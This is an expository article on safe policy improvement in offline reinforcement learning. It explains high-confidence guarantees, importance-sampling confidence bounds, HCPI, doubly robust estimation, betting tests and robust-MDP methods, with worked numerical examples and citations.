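# Safe policy improvement: high-confidence guarantees that a policy learned from logged data is no worse than the baseline

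## What does safe policy improvement promise?

Safe policy improvement (SPI) is a problem in offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns how to act from a fixed record of past decisions, without trying anything new. The record comes from an existing rule for making decisions, called the baseline policy. From it, the algorithm must compute a new policy that, with high probability, performs no worse than the baseline, apart from a small stated loss. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) defines a "safe" policy similarly, as one guaranteed to perform at least as well as a given baseline.

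The problem arises where a bad update would be harmful and experiments are not possible. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, give the example of gas turbines. The operator has recordings of a conventional controller, perhaps no simulator, and good reason not to let a learning algorithm explore on the machine. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, point to crop management and clinical tests, where the outcome of a treatment may become clear only after several years, and to software that runs on many devices and can't be patched quickly. In any of these settings, a bad policy could stay in use for a long time.

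Some researchers now use the term more widely. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) applies it to online learning, where the policy keeps collecting data as it changes, but also notes that existing guarantees largely concern the offline, tabular case. "Tabular" means the states and actions are few enough to list and count.

### The environment and the log

The standard model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP) with a finite set S of states and a finite set A of actions. Taking action a in state s leads to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a) and yields a reward whose absolute value is at most a known bound Rmax. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, gives later rewards less weight. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, so at γ = 0.95 a reward 20 steps ahead counts for about a third as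 much as an immediate one.

A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its performance in an environment M, written ρ(π, M), is the expected discounted sum of rewards from the initial state:

ρ(π, M) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Since the rewards have a bound, so does performance. It lies between −Vmax and Vmax, where Vmax is at most Rmax/(1 − γ).

Nobody knows the true transition probabilities. The algorithm has only the log, a list of transitions that each record a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The count N(s,a) is the number of times action a occurs in state s in the log, and N(s,a,s′) is the number of those occasions on which s′ came next. The estimated model, M̂, treats the observed frequencies as if they were the true probabilities:

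P̂(s′ | s, a) = N(s,a,s′) / N(s,a)

Statisticians call this the maximum-likelihood estimate, so many papers call the estimated model the "MLE-MDP". The formula is undefined where N(s,a) is zero, and conventions for this case differ. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) disables the action in that state, while *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives every next state the same probability. More importantly, as *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) notes, the model does not represent the uncertainty in its estimates, so a frequency from two observations enters it the same way as a frequency from two thousand.

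### Why basic offline learning fails

Basic offline learning ("Basic RL" in the paper by Laroche and colleagues) uses the log to estimate a model, then deploys the policy that performs best in that model. It ignores all uncertainty in the estimates, and a small example shows the harm this can cause.

For example, an environment might have one state and one decision, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so that a policy's performance is its success rate. The baseline nearly always takes one familiar action, which succeeds 60% of the time. Each of the twenty other actions has a true success rate of 30%. The log holds 5,000 trials of the familiar action and two of each other action.

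An action with a 30% success rate succeeds in both of its trials with probability 0.3² = 0.09. The probability that at least one of the twenty poor actions does so is 1 − 0.91²⁰, or about 85%. In the estimated model that action always succeeds, so basic offline learning switches to it, and the actual success rate falls from about 60% to 30%.

Each estimate in this example is unbiased, but picking the highest of many introduces error when some are very noisy, because the highest is then likely to be too high by chance. More trials of the other actions would reduce this error, though slowly, while more trials of the familiar action would not. With nine trials of each of the others, there is still a 40% chance that one of them exceeds 60% in the log. With 24 trials each, the chance drops to about 2%, but collecting that many with the same baseline would require a log twelve times as long.

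In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) proved a formal version of this intuition for one-state problems with rewards between 0 and 1. For any log size of at least 500 and any ε below 0.3, there is a problem in which each trial logs the best action with probability at least 91%, yet choosing the action with the highest observed average loses at least ε in expectation. This problem can differ for each log size. In any fixed problem where the baseline occasionally tries every action, a long enough log would eventually correct the error, but an operator cannot tell from the log's length alone whether it is long enough.

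In a problem with many states, overestimating the value of one action also inflates the values of the states that lead to it, because each state's value depends on the values of the states that follow. Chen and colleagues warn that errors from poorly covered state-action pairs can propagate this way through the whole value calculation unless the algorithm limits their spread.

Laroche and colleagues saw the effect in a simulated 5 × 5 grid with four actions, where a move goes in the intended direction only 75% of the time. The baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Basic offline learning beat the baseline on average, but its average did not rise steadily with log size because it fairly often produced catastrophic policies, at times even from very large logs. They attribute this to the baseline taking some actions so rarely that a few of the grid's 100 state-action pairs appear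 only once or twice even in a big dataset. A second experiment supports this explanation. When the logs came from a policy that chose actions uniformly at random, the irregularity disappeared, and basic offline learning became safe at 100 trajectories (complete runs through the grid).

### The guarantee

SPI requires the algorithm's output π to satisfy

Pr( ρ(π, M) ≥ ρ(π₀, M) − ζ ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here π₀ is the baseline and M is the true environment, so both performances are true values, not estimates. The allowed loss ζ is how far the new policy may fall below the baseline, in the same units as performance. The error probability δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. If the baseline succeeds 60% of the time and the user sets ζ = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, then with probability at least 95% the new policy must succeed at least 55% of the time. In the example above, basic offline learning has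 an 85% chance of producing a policy that succeeds less than 55% of the time.

The formula is easier to satisfy than the name "improvement" suggests. An algorithm that ignores the log and returns the baseline unchanged satisfies it with ζ = 0 and δ = 0. At the other extreme, any policy satisfies it once ζ reaches 2Vmax, because no two performances can differ by more than that. A guarantee is therefore informative only when ζ is small, and useful only alongside a second aim, usually to find the policy with the highest estimated performance among those that meet the condition. Galesloot and colleagues note that because ζ is slack, a policy may meet the guarantee without improving on the baseline. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) is stricter and requires a high-probability certificate that a new policy outperforms the baseline before the user adopts it.

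SPI also differs from much of the theory of offline learning in its benchmark. It compares the learned policy with the one already in use, whereas Chen and colleagues, for instance, bound the gap between the learned policy and the best possible one. SPI's benchmark is easier to meet, but it is often the one that matters to someone with a working system.

### What is random: the log or the environment?

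The notation doesn't show what the probability in the formula ranges over. There are two readings, which *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) compares.

In the frequentist reading, the environment is fixed and the log is random. If the baseline ran many times in the same environment, each run would leave a new log, and the algorithm would compute a policy from each log. The guarantee holds if at most a fraction δ of those logs lead to a policy that falls more than ζ below the baseline. This must be true in every environment, so the guarantee requires no prior beliefs about the environment. Researchers can check such a claim by simulation. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the method in *Policy Learning with Abstention* kept its error rate at or below 5%. The frequentist guarantee applies to the procedure, so it doesn't give the probability that the policy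 computed from a particular log is good.

The Bayesian reading does give such a probability. It treats the log as fixed and the environment as random. The user starts with a prior distribution over possible environments and updates it on the log to get a posterior. The guarantee holds if the environments in which the new policy stays within the allowed loss have a total posterior probability of at least 1 − δ.

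The Bayesian form goes back to the percentile criterion, which Delage and Mannor (2010) studied in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*. Their starting point was that designers estimate the parameters of a model from data, and that a strategy's actual performance then often differs a good deal from what they expected. The criterion is to choose a policy π and a number y so as to

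maximise y, subject to Pr( ρ(π, M) ≥ y | log ) ≥ 1 − δ

y is the highest performance that the user can count on with confidence 1 − δ. Finding it exactly is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known for large problems. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also reports an approximation by Delage and Mannor. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(δn), where n is the count of the least-tried state-action pair in the log, so rarely tried actions again limit the accuracy. Laroche and colleagues adapted the criterion to SPI by replacing the fixed level y with the baseline's performance minus ζ and maximising the expected performance under the posterior.

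The two readings can lead to opposite conclusions about the same decision. In the earlier example, an action could have two successes in two trials. Under a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the posterior probability that its true rate is below x is x³. The probability that it is below the familiar action's 60% is therefore 0.6³, or about 22%, so the action is better with probability 78%. A user who had set δ = 0.25 could switch to it and satisfy the Bayesian guarantee. Yet in the example's environment, where all twenty actions have a rate of 30%, the same rule switches to a worse action for 85% of logs.

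Both calculations are correct. The frequentist one has to account for twenty actions each having had a chance to get lucky. The Bayesian one does not, provided that the prior treats the actions as independent, because the 78% then stays the same however many other actions there were. But the Bayesian result depends on the prior, and a uniform, independent prior makes it very improbable that all twenty actions are equally poor. With a better prior, the results for each action would also inform the estimates for the others. The twenty actions together would typically show about 12 successes in 40 trials, which strongly suggests that the perfect record was luck. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) recommends hierarchical Bayesian models of this kind because they can generalise among states even when data are scarce.

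Papers do not always distinguish the readings. Laroche and colleagues start from the posterior form of the criterion and call their bounds Bayesian, but their proof uses no prior. It bounds the distance between the estimated and true transition probabilities, with probability 1 − δ, as a function of the counts. This probability is over random logs from a fixed environment, so the guarantee is frequentist. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, and Galesloot and colleagues reason the same way, from a set of models around the estimate that contains the true environment with high probability.

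### How bad are the failures?

The guarantee limits the probability that the new policy is worse than the baseline to at most δ, but it does not limit how much worse the policy can be. A policy that performs slightly worse than the baseline and one that performs far worse count equally toward δ.

For this reason, experimenters also report the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. Laroche and colleagues define the X%-CVaR as the mean performance over the worst X% of runs. Each run generates a log, computes a policy from it and measures that policy's performance. They did 100,000 runs, so their 1%-CVaR is the average over the worst 1,000. CVaR can be far lower than the ordinary mean. In the example with 24 trials of each poor action, basic offline learning has a mean success rate of 59.4%, almost level with the baseline's 59.8%. But about 2% of logs still lead it to choose a poor action, so the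 worst 1% of runs all end with one, and the 1%-CVaR is 30%.

### No worse on average is not the same as harmless

The "worst" cases in the 1%-CVaR are unlucky draws of the log. Each policy's performance is already an average over everything that can happen when the policy is used, so it can hide serious harm to a minority. Suppose a baseline treatment gives every patient a benefit of 6. A new policy gives 95 patients in 100 a benefit of 10 and harms the other five, at −60 each. Its average is 6.5, so it passes the SPI test even when no loss is allowed.

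Scholl and colleagues call safety an "overloaded term" in reinforcement learning. In SPI, it concerns uncertainty about the environment's parameters, not the randomness that remains when those parameters are known. Galesloot and colleagues accordingly distinguish performance guarantees from safety guarantees. SPI guarantees performance but only assumes that the baseline is safe, so ruling out particular harms requires an additional constraint.

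There are two main strategies for meeting the performance guarantee. The first, high-confidence policy improvement (HCPI), tests a finished policy on held-out logs and releases it only if it passes. The second restricts in advance which policies the algorithm may learn. For example, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) keeps to the baseline wherever data are scarce.

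## Can a new policy be tested on old logs before it is used?

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) introduced HCPI, a method that uses the baseline's logs to estimate how well a new policy would perform. The policy passes only if a lower confidence bound on its performance is high enough. The user chooses an error probability δ and a minimum performance ρ₋. The algorithm returns either a policy or "no solution found", in which case the baseline stays in use. The probability of returning a policy that performs below ρ₋ is at most δ, so setting ρ₋ to the baseline's performance minus ζ gives the SPI guarantee.

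### Reweighting the log

The log shows the results of the baseline's choices, but the new policy would choose differently. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each trajectory τ a weight, the product over its steps t of

π(aₜ | sₜ) / π₀(aₜ | sₜ)

A trajectory's weight is the product, over its steps, of the new policy's probability of the logged action divided by the baseline's. The trajectory's return R(τ) is the discounted sum of its rewards, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Multiplying the return by the weight gives the importance-weighted return X, whose expected value is the new policy's performance.

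For example, suppose a problem has one decision, and the baseline takes action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time. A succeeds in 60% of cases and B in 80%. A new policy that reverses the proportions would succeed 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 78% of the time. In the baseline's log, each trial of A gets a weight of 1/9 and each trial of B a weight of 9. The expected weighted result is 0.9 × 0.6 × 1/9 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 9 = 0.78, which equals the new policy's success rate.

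Transition probabilities affect a trajectory's probability equally under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio that gives the weight. HCPI therefore has the major advantage of needing neither a model of the environment nor a finite set of states. The state can be a list of real numbers or a partial observation of the environment, as long as both policies act only on what the log records.

The method needs the baseline's action probabilities, and the baseline must have some randomness. If the new policy takes actions that the baseline never takes, the estimate is too low because the log has no trajectories containing those actions. This error is safe, but it makes improvements hard to detect. With a fully deterministic baseline, the estimate can't include any benefit from what the new policy does differently. HCPI also assumes that the environment will keep behaving as it did when the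 log was made.

### A lower bound that tolerates huge weights

The average of the importance-weighted returns is correct in expectation but can be far off in any one log. HCPI therefore needs a lower confidence bound, a number that lies below the true performance with probability at least 1 − δ. Standard bounds fail here because the weights can be enormous. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, showed this on a 20-step version of Mountain Car, a benchmark in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. In 100,000 trajectories, the mean importance-weighted return was 0.191 and the largest about 316, but the largest possible value was over a billion. They computed four 95% lower bounds from the same data:

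| Bound | How it treats large values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Penalty proportional to the largest possible value, shrinking as 1/√n | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Same, but this penalty shrinks as 1/n, with a separate one for the sample variance | −129,703 |
| Anderson | Depends on the largest observed value | 0.055 |
| Truncated empirical Bernstein (new) | Caps every value at c | 0.154 |

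Performance lies between 0 and 1, so the two negative bounds are useless. The new bound replaces each Xᵢ with Yᵢ = min(Xᵢ, c). With probability at least 1 − δ,

ρ(π) ≥ Ȳ − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n)

where n is the number of trajectories, and Ȳ and V are the mean and sample variance of the capped values. The bound is valid because capping can only lower an average, so a number below the capped mean is also below the true one. The penalty for range now depends on c instead of on the largest possible value. A high cap makes this penalty large, while a low cap discards too much of the return. In the Mountain Car data the best cap was around 100. The cap must not depend on the data that go into the bound, so the method chooses it on one twentieth of the trajectories and computes the bound on the rest.

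In the previous section's log of 5,040 trials, one rare action succeeded both times it was taken. If the baseline takes that action with probability 2/5,040, a policy that always takes it has an estimated success rate of 100%. But the capped mean is 2c/5,040, or about 0.0004c, and the range penalty at δ = 0.05 is about 0.0017c. The lower bound is therefore negative for every cap, and the policy fails the test. The action would need at least 22 logged successes for the bound to be above zero.

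### Two cheaper bounds

The truncated bound makes no false assumptions about the data, but it is very cautious. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) notes that the bound needs too much data for fields such as robotics. Thomas and colleagues therefore offer two alternatives, which they call "semi-safe" because each relies on a false but reasonable assumption.

Student's t-test and the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap can both give an approximate lower bound on the new policy's expected return. The t-test treats the average importance-weighted return as normally distributed. This becomes accurate as the number of returns grows, but slowly when a few values are very large. The BCa bootstrap draws 2,000 new samples from the observed returns, with replacement, and takes the mean of each. It uses the low end of these means as the bound, after correcting for bias and skew. It assumes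 that the observed returns represent the true distribution well.

To compare the three, Thomas and colleagues drew samples of 20 to 2,000 values from a skewed gamma distribution with a known mean and computed 95% lower bounds, repeating this 100,000 times for each sample size. The truncated bound never exceeded the true mean. The t-test was too cautious on small samples, but its error rate approached the permitted 5% as the samples grew. BCa's error rate stayed near 5% throughout. The gamma distribution has a lighter tail than the Mountain Car returns, so this test is weak evidence about error rates when the values that matter most are too rare to appear in the log.

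In practice, researchers often choose the t-test because it is convenient. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which applies a similar safety test to the fine-tuning of language models, also uses it.

### One candidate, one test

Each of these bounds holds for a policy chosen without looking at the test data. If an algorithm tests two policies on the same log and releases either one that passes, its error probability can reach 2δ. If 20 policies are all below the required level and the tests are independent, each with δ = 0.05, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This is the multiple-testing problem, and searching through thousands of policies makes it far worse.

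HCPI avoids this problem by splitting the log into a training set, with one fifth of the trajectories, and a test set, with the rest. The algorithm can search without restriction on the training set, but it must choose a single candidate. It then uses the test set to compute that candidate's lower bound, once, and returns the candidate if the bound is at least ρ₋. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

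Any offline learning algorithm could supply the candidate, but one that doesn't account for the test may produce policies with little chance of passing. HCPI's own search uses the training set to predict each policy's lower bound on the larger test set. It then picks the policy with the best estimated performance among those predicted to pass. If none are predicted to pass, it picks the one with the highest predicted bound.

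On a small training set this search overfits: it finds a policy that looks excellent there and then fails the test. Overfitting doesn't threaten the guarantee, but it wastes the log. As a remedy, Thomas and colleagues restrict the search to mixtures of the baseline and another policy,

απ(a | s) + (1 − α)π₀(a | s)

With α = 0.5, an action that the baseline takes with probability 0.4 can have any probability from 0.2 to 0.7 under the candidate policy. A small α keeps the candidate close to the baseline, which limits both overfitting and possible gains. The algorithm chooses α by cross-validation, repeatedly optimising a policy on most of the training set and scoring it on the rest.

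The simplest way to test several policies on the same data is the union bound, which tests each of m policies at error probability δ/m. In the truncated bound, this changes ln(2/δ) to ln(2m/δ). For 20 policies at δ = 0.05, the logarithm rises from 3.7 to 6.7, so keeping the penalties the same size takes about 1.8 times as much data. This is practical for a short list fixed in advance. *SNPL* (2025) gives lower bounds that remain valid even after an algorithm has selected policies on the same data, provided that the selection meets a defined stability condition. Its finite-sample version also uses a union bound and may be conservative in practice.

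HCPI also accepts or rejects a candidate policy as a whole, so it can fall back to the baseline everywhere because of doubt about a few states. For one-step decisions between two treatments, *Policy Learning with Abstention* proposes a rule that defers to a default only in some cases. It uses half of the data to find a set of near-optimal policies, and the other half to choose one to compare with the best policy from the first half. The rule defers wherever the two disagree.

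### The 2015 experiments

Thomas and colleagues tested HCPI on a 4 × 4 grid, on Mountain Car and on a digital marketing problem. They set δ to 0.05 and ρ₋ to an estimate of the initial policy's performance. On Mountain Car they ran 100 trials at each of several log sizes. With 50 trajectories, the version using the truncated bound never changed the policy. It produced safe improvements with 900 trajectories, or with 400 when α was chosen by cross-validation. The t-test version needed less data, and the BCa version needed the least. At 5,000 trajectories, all three versions reached an optimal policy.

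In the marketing problem, a policy chose which of two classes of advertisement to show each visitor to a company's website. The policies ran in a simulator fitted to data from a Fortune 20 company. In the companion paper's version, a visit lasted up to 20 steps and only about 0.38% of random choices led to a click, so most trajectories contained no feedback. HCPI still found improvements there from a few thousand trajectories or fewer.

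The observed error rate, or how often the algorithm wrongly declared a policy safe, was zero on the grid and in the marketing problem and below 0.6% on Mountain Car, all far below the permitted 5%. This is expected for the truncated bound because it is so cautious. For the other two bounds it is encouraging but limited evidence, particularly in the marketing problem, which had only ten trials. If 5% of such trials contained an error, ten independent trials would still show none 60% of the time.

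### Repeating the procedure

When a new policy passes the test and is used, it produces new logs that allow another test. Thomas and colleagues call this repeated version Daedalus. It keeps a list of approved policies, starting with the initial one, and always runs the one with the best estimated performance. After each batch of trajectories, it adds a fifth of them to the training set and the rest to the test set, then looks for a new candidate. Whenever it approves a policy, it discards the old test set, since those trajectories have influenced which policy runs next. A variant, Daedalus2, keeps them so that the test set can grow, but its strict guarantee no longer holds after the first change of policy.

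Improving a policy in several rounds, with new data collected between them, makes better use of data than a single round. With 200 Mountain Car trajectories and either of the two bounds that need less data, a single round of HCPI reached a mean normalised return of about 0.6, while Daedalus2, which repeats the process, reached 0.7 to 0.86. Each improved policy visits better parts of the problem, so its logs give tighter bounds for still better policies.

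The risk of error accumulates over repeated rounds, however. Each round has an error probability of at most δ, so the probability of at least one error over k rounds is at most min{1, kδ}. The 2015 paper misprinted this bound as min{1, 2δ}, and Thomas (2017) corrected it in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*. At δ = 0.05, the corrected bound reaches 50% after ten rounds and 100% after twenty, when it no longer guarantees anything. Thomas adds that the bound may not be tight. If the rounds were independent, the probability would be at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᵏ, or 40% after ten rounds, but they share training data, and he left open whether this smaller bound still holds. A user who wants an overall error probability of at most 5% can set δ to 0.05/k in each round.

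In Daedalus, ρ₋ also stays fixed unless the user raises it, so even the tenth policy has a guarantee only against the original baseline. The baseline's performance is also an estimate, and if that estimate is too low, a policy worse than the baseline can pass the test. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) addresses both issues for one-step problems such as ranking search results. Its algorithm replaces the deployed policy only when the new policy's lower bound is at least the deployed policy's upper bound. Either bound can fail, so the error probability is 2δ at each time. However, the algorithm learns and tests on the same log, which creates the dependence that HCPI removes by splitting the data.

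When the logs come from one policy, candidates that resemble it also pass the test more easily, whether or not they are the best available, because their estimates have lower variance. Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018), who point this out in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, suggest running several different approved policies at once and collecting an equal share of the data from each.

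### Long horizons

The main weakness of importance sampling is that its weights can become extreme over many steps. Suppose there are two actions at each step. The baseline takes each with probability 0.5, while the new policy takes one, the favoured action, with probability 0.9. Each favoured action in the log multiplies the weight by 1.8, and each unfavoured action multiplies it by 0.2. Ten favoured actions in a row give a weight of 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, and fifty give about 6 × 10¹². A fifty-step trajectory with 25 favoured actions has a weight of about 8 × 10⁻¹².

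The average weight is still exactly 1, but it depends on trajectories that the log almost certainly lacks. Under the new policy, 62% of fifty-step trajectories contain at least 45 favoured actions. Under the baseline, about two in a billion do. A log of ordinary size therefore provides almost no information about how the new policy would perform over a full run. The guarantee still holds with the truncated bound, but the result is nearly always "no solution found". Mixing the new policy with the baseline at α = 0.5 lowers the factor from 1.8 to 1.4. This reduces the ten-step weight to 29, but the fifty-step weight is 20 million, which is still far too large to be useful. In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026), importance-sampling values often became too large for the computer's number format.

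Guo, Thomas and Brunskill proved in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) that the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the number of steps, H. In their example, the only reward is 1 for taking action a₁ at all H steps. The baseline chooses between two actions at random, and the new policy always takes a₁. A logged trajectory earns the reward with probability 2⁻ᴴ and then has a weight of 2ᴴ, so the variance of the importance sampling estimate from n trajectories is (2ᴴ − 1)/n. Weighted importance sampling, a common variant that divides by the sum of the weights, gives an estimate of 0 until the first successful trajectory appears and 1 from then on. At 20 steps, the first success takes about a million trajectories on average.

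No method could do well on that log, because it rarely contains the part of the environment that matters. But importance sampling can also fail when the log is informative. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes a case in which a moderately large log from a random policy should be enough to evaluate any policy, yet the variance of the importance sampling estimate for a deterministic policy is still exponential. Importance sampling weights each trajectory as a whole, so it doesn't use the fact that different trajectories pass through the same states and that data from one could help in evaluating others.

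Guo and colleagues propose two ways to shorten the product. If both policies choose among the same fixed multi-step routines, called options, the weight needs one factor per routine instead of one per step. Routines of at least J steps lower the worst-case growth from 2ᴴ to 2^(H/J). In a simulated taxi problem, routines of up to three steps reduced the squared error about tenfold. This method only helps if the baseline already chooses among such routines. The second method, INCRIS, weights each reward using only the most recent factors, and chooses how many to keep by estimating the bias from dropping the rest. It also reduced the error at least tenfold, in a problem made of fifty nearly independent episodes. Because some bias remains, the lower bounds above no longer apply without adjustment.

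### Doubly robust estimation

Another approach is to use a model without having to trust it. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, start from a rough estimate Q̂(s,a) of the return that follows each action under the new policy, perhaps from a model fitted to separate data. V̂(s) is its average over the new policy's actions. Working backwards from the end of a trajectory, they compute

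Dₜ = V̂(sₜ) + wₜ (rₜ + γDₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ))

where wₜ is the weight factor for step t alone, and D is zero after the last step. The value D₁ at the first step is the trajectory's estimate. The model makes a prediction, and importance sampling corrects only the prediction's error. If the prediction is good, the large weights multiply small numbers. If it is bad, the estimate is still correct in expectation, because the baseline's action probabilities are known. With Q̂ = 0 the formula reduces to a stepwise form of importance sampling.

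Jiang and Li's variance formula for doubly robust estimation shows that a good Q̂ removes the variance from the baseline's random choice of actions, but squared weights still multiply the variance from random transitions and rewards. If nothing is known about how different histories relate to one another, no unbiased estimator can have lower variance than theirs with a perfect Q̂. Doubly robust estimation can therefore greatly reduce the data needed, but it doesn't remove the exponential growth in a random environment. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) extends the method by mixing in more of the model's prediction, which adds some bias but often lowered the mean squared error by orders of magnitude.

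Jiang and Li also tried their estimator in safe policy improvement, on a 100-step Mountain Car problem with a random baseline. It achieved much larger gains than importance sampling, which couldn't approve policies very different from the baseline. To check that their estimator wasn't merely more permissive, they then tested it on candidates trained to perform as badly as possible. With 5,000 trajectories, the estimator was at least as safe as importance sampling. This check is useful but doesn't guarantee safety, because the bounds were normal approximations. The procedure also picked the best of 40 combinations of data split and mixing rate, which again raises the multiple-testing problem.

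### Bounds from betting

Much of the recent progress comes from a different kind of bound, which treats the test as a series of bets. *The Certification Exponent* (Wang, 2026) applies it to the difference between two policies. For a trajectory with weight w and return R, the expected value of (w − 1)R is the new policy's performance minus the baseline's, so the test needs no separate estimate of the baseline's performance.

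In a betting test, a gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and chooses a stake λ before seeing each trajectory. The trajectory multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(w − 1)R, where w is its importance weight and R is its return. If the new policy is no better than the baseline, no staking plan has a positive expected profit, and the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. At δ = 0.05, the test approves the new policy once the wealth reaches 20. With returns between 0 and 1, a trajectory can't lose more than the stake, however large the weights are, so the test needs no penalty for their range. Because the guarantee covers the whole sequence, the user can check after every trajectory without weakening it. Testing several candidates still requires a correction. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) uses a betting bound to choose among candidates and corrects for their number with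 a union bound. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (2025) gives betting bounds for one-step problems, with a guaranteed limit on their width.

Wang also proves that if the baseline's action probabilities are known, every valid test of this kind needs at least ln(1/δ)/K* trajectories on average. K* measures how far the log's distribution is from that of the nearest environment in which the new policy is no improvement. If K* = 0.01, the minimum is 300 trajectories at δ = 0.05. If K* = 0 because the log contains too little information about the new policy's actions, no amount of data is enough. Changing the estimator, for example from importance sampling to a doubly robust one, does not change K*.

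In simulations, Wang's test typically needed 1.13 to 1.64 times this minimum. Tests in the style of the 2015 truncated bound needed 9 to 52 times more trajectories, or failed. Most of the problems were small, with horizons of at most five steps in one benchmark, so the size of the gain in realistic applications is unknown. But the result suggests that much of HCPI's need for data came from its bounds rather than from the task.

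The rest of the difficulty comes from the task itself. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (2026) constructs a problem with only two hidden states per step, in which the baseline chooses actions based on its memory and gives every action a probability of at least 1/6. The new policy's performance is either 1/4 or 3/4. To tell which with 95% confidence, any method needs at least about 370 trajectories when there are ten steps and 4 billion when there are fifty.

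Reducing the data further therefore requires assumptions. Wang shows that if an assumption halves the data a test needs but is wrong in the least favourable way, an error probability of 5% becomes about 22%. The most valuable assumption is that the log records the full state of a Markov decision process. *What is the Long-Term Value of Reliability?* (2026) notes that efficient evaluation methods exist under this assumption, and that without it even doubly robust methods generally have a variance that grows exponentially with the horizon. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the best achievable variance under the assumption is polynomial in the horizon.

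## Can a model with known error bounds protect the baseline?

If a log records the full state of a Markov decision process, an algorithm can use the log to estimate a model of the process instead of reweighting trajectories. A safer approach than basic offline learning bounds the model's errors, then looks for a policy that is no worse than the baseline in any environment within those bounds. Petrik and colleagues developed this approach in 2016.

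### The admissible set

For each state-action pair, an error bound e(s,a) limits how far the true transition probabilities can be from the estimates:

Σ | P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a) | ≤ e(s,a), summing over all next states s′

The left side is the L1 distance. Moving 10% of the probability from one next state to another gives a distance of 0.2, and the maximum is 2. The admissible set Ξ contains every MDP that satisfies the bound at all state-action pairs. Petrik and colleagues assume the rewards are known, while Laroche and colleagues also allow each reward to be off by up to e(s,a)Rmax.

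Weissman's inequality shows how large e(s,a) must be. For a pair with N independent observations,

Pr( L1 distance ≥ ε ) ≤ (2^|S| − 2) exp(−Nε²/2)

The exponential term limits the chance of a large error in the probability of landing in one particular set of next states. The L1 distance is twice the largest such error, so the inequality has to cover all 2^|S| − 2 sets that could matter. Dividing δ equally among the |S||A| pairs then gives

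e(s,a) = √( (2 / N(s,a)) · ln( |S||A| 2^|S| / δ ) )

With this choice, Ξ contains the true environment with probability at least 1 − δ. When it does, the performance bounds computed from Ξ hold for all policies at once, so an algorithm can search through any number of policies without the multiple-testing problem that arises in HCPI.

Halving the bound takes four times as many observations. In a grid with 25 states and four actions, at δ = 0.05, e(s,a) is about 7.06/√N(s,a). With 12 or fewer observations of a pair, the bound is above 2 and so rules out nothing. With 200 observations, it is 0.5. The admissible set still includes environments in which the action leads to the worst state in the grid a quarter of the time, even if the log contains no such transition.

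### Three objectives

The oldest way to use such a set is the robust MDP, which maximises worst-case performance:

max over π of min over M ∈ Ξ of ρ(π, M)

This is tractable when the worst case can be chosen separately for each state-action pair, a property that *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calls rectangularity. The set Ξ has this property, so an algorithm can work backwards through the states as in an ordinary MDP, except that before computing each pair's value it moves e(s,a)/2 of the probability from the best next states to the worst one.

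The standard method adds a safety test because a policy with good worst-case performance may not be better than the baseline. This test accepts the robust policy only if its lowest performance in Ξ exceeds the baseline's highest performance in Ξ. Otherwise, the method keeps the baseline.

Petrik and colleagues instead maximise the worst-case gain over the baseline:

max over π of min over M ∈ Ξ of [ ρ(π, M) − ρ(π₀, M) ]

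They call this minimising robust baseline regret. The baseline is one of the policies the method can choose, and its gain over itself is zero in every environment, so the chosen policy's worst-case gain is at least zero. If Ξ contains the true environment, the chosen policy's true gain is at least its worst-case gain, so the policy is no worse than the baseline, without any margin for loss.

Laroche and colleagues use the worst case only as a constraint:

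max over π of ρ(π, M̂), subject to ρ(π, M) ≥ ρ(π₀, M) − ζ for every M ∈ Ξ

This objective selects the policy with the best estimated performance among those that are safe throughout the set. Galesloot and colleagues still used this formulation in 2026.

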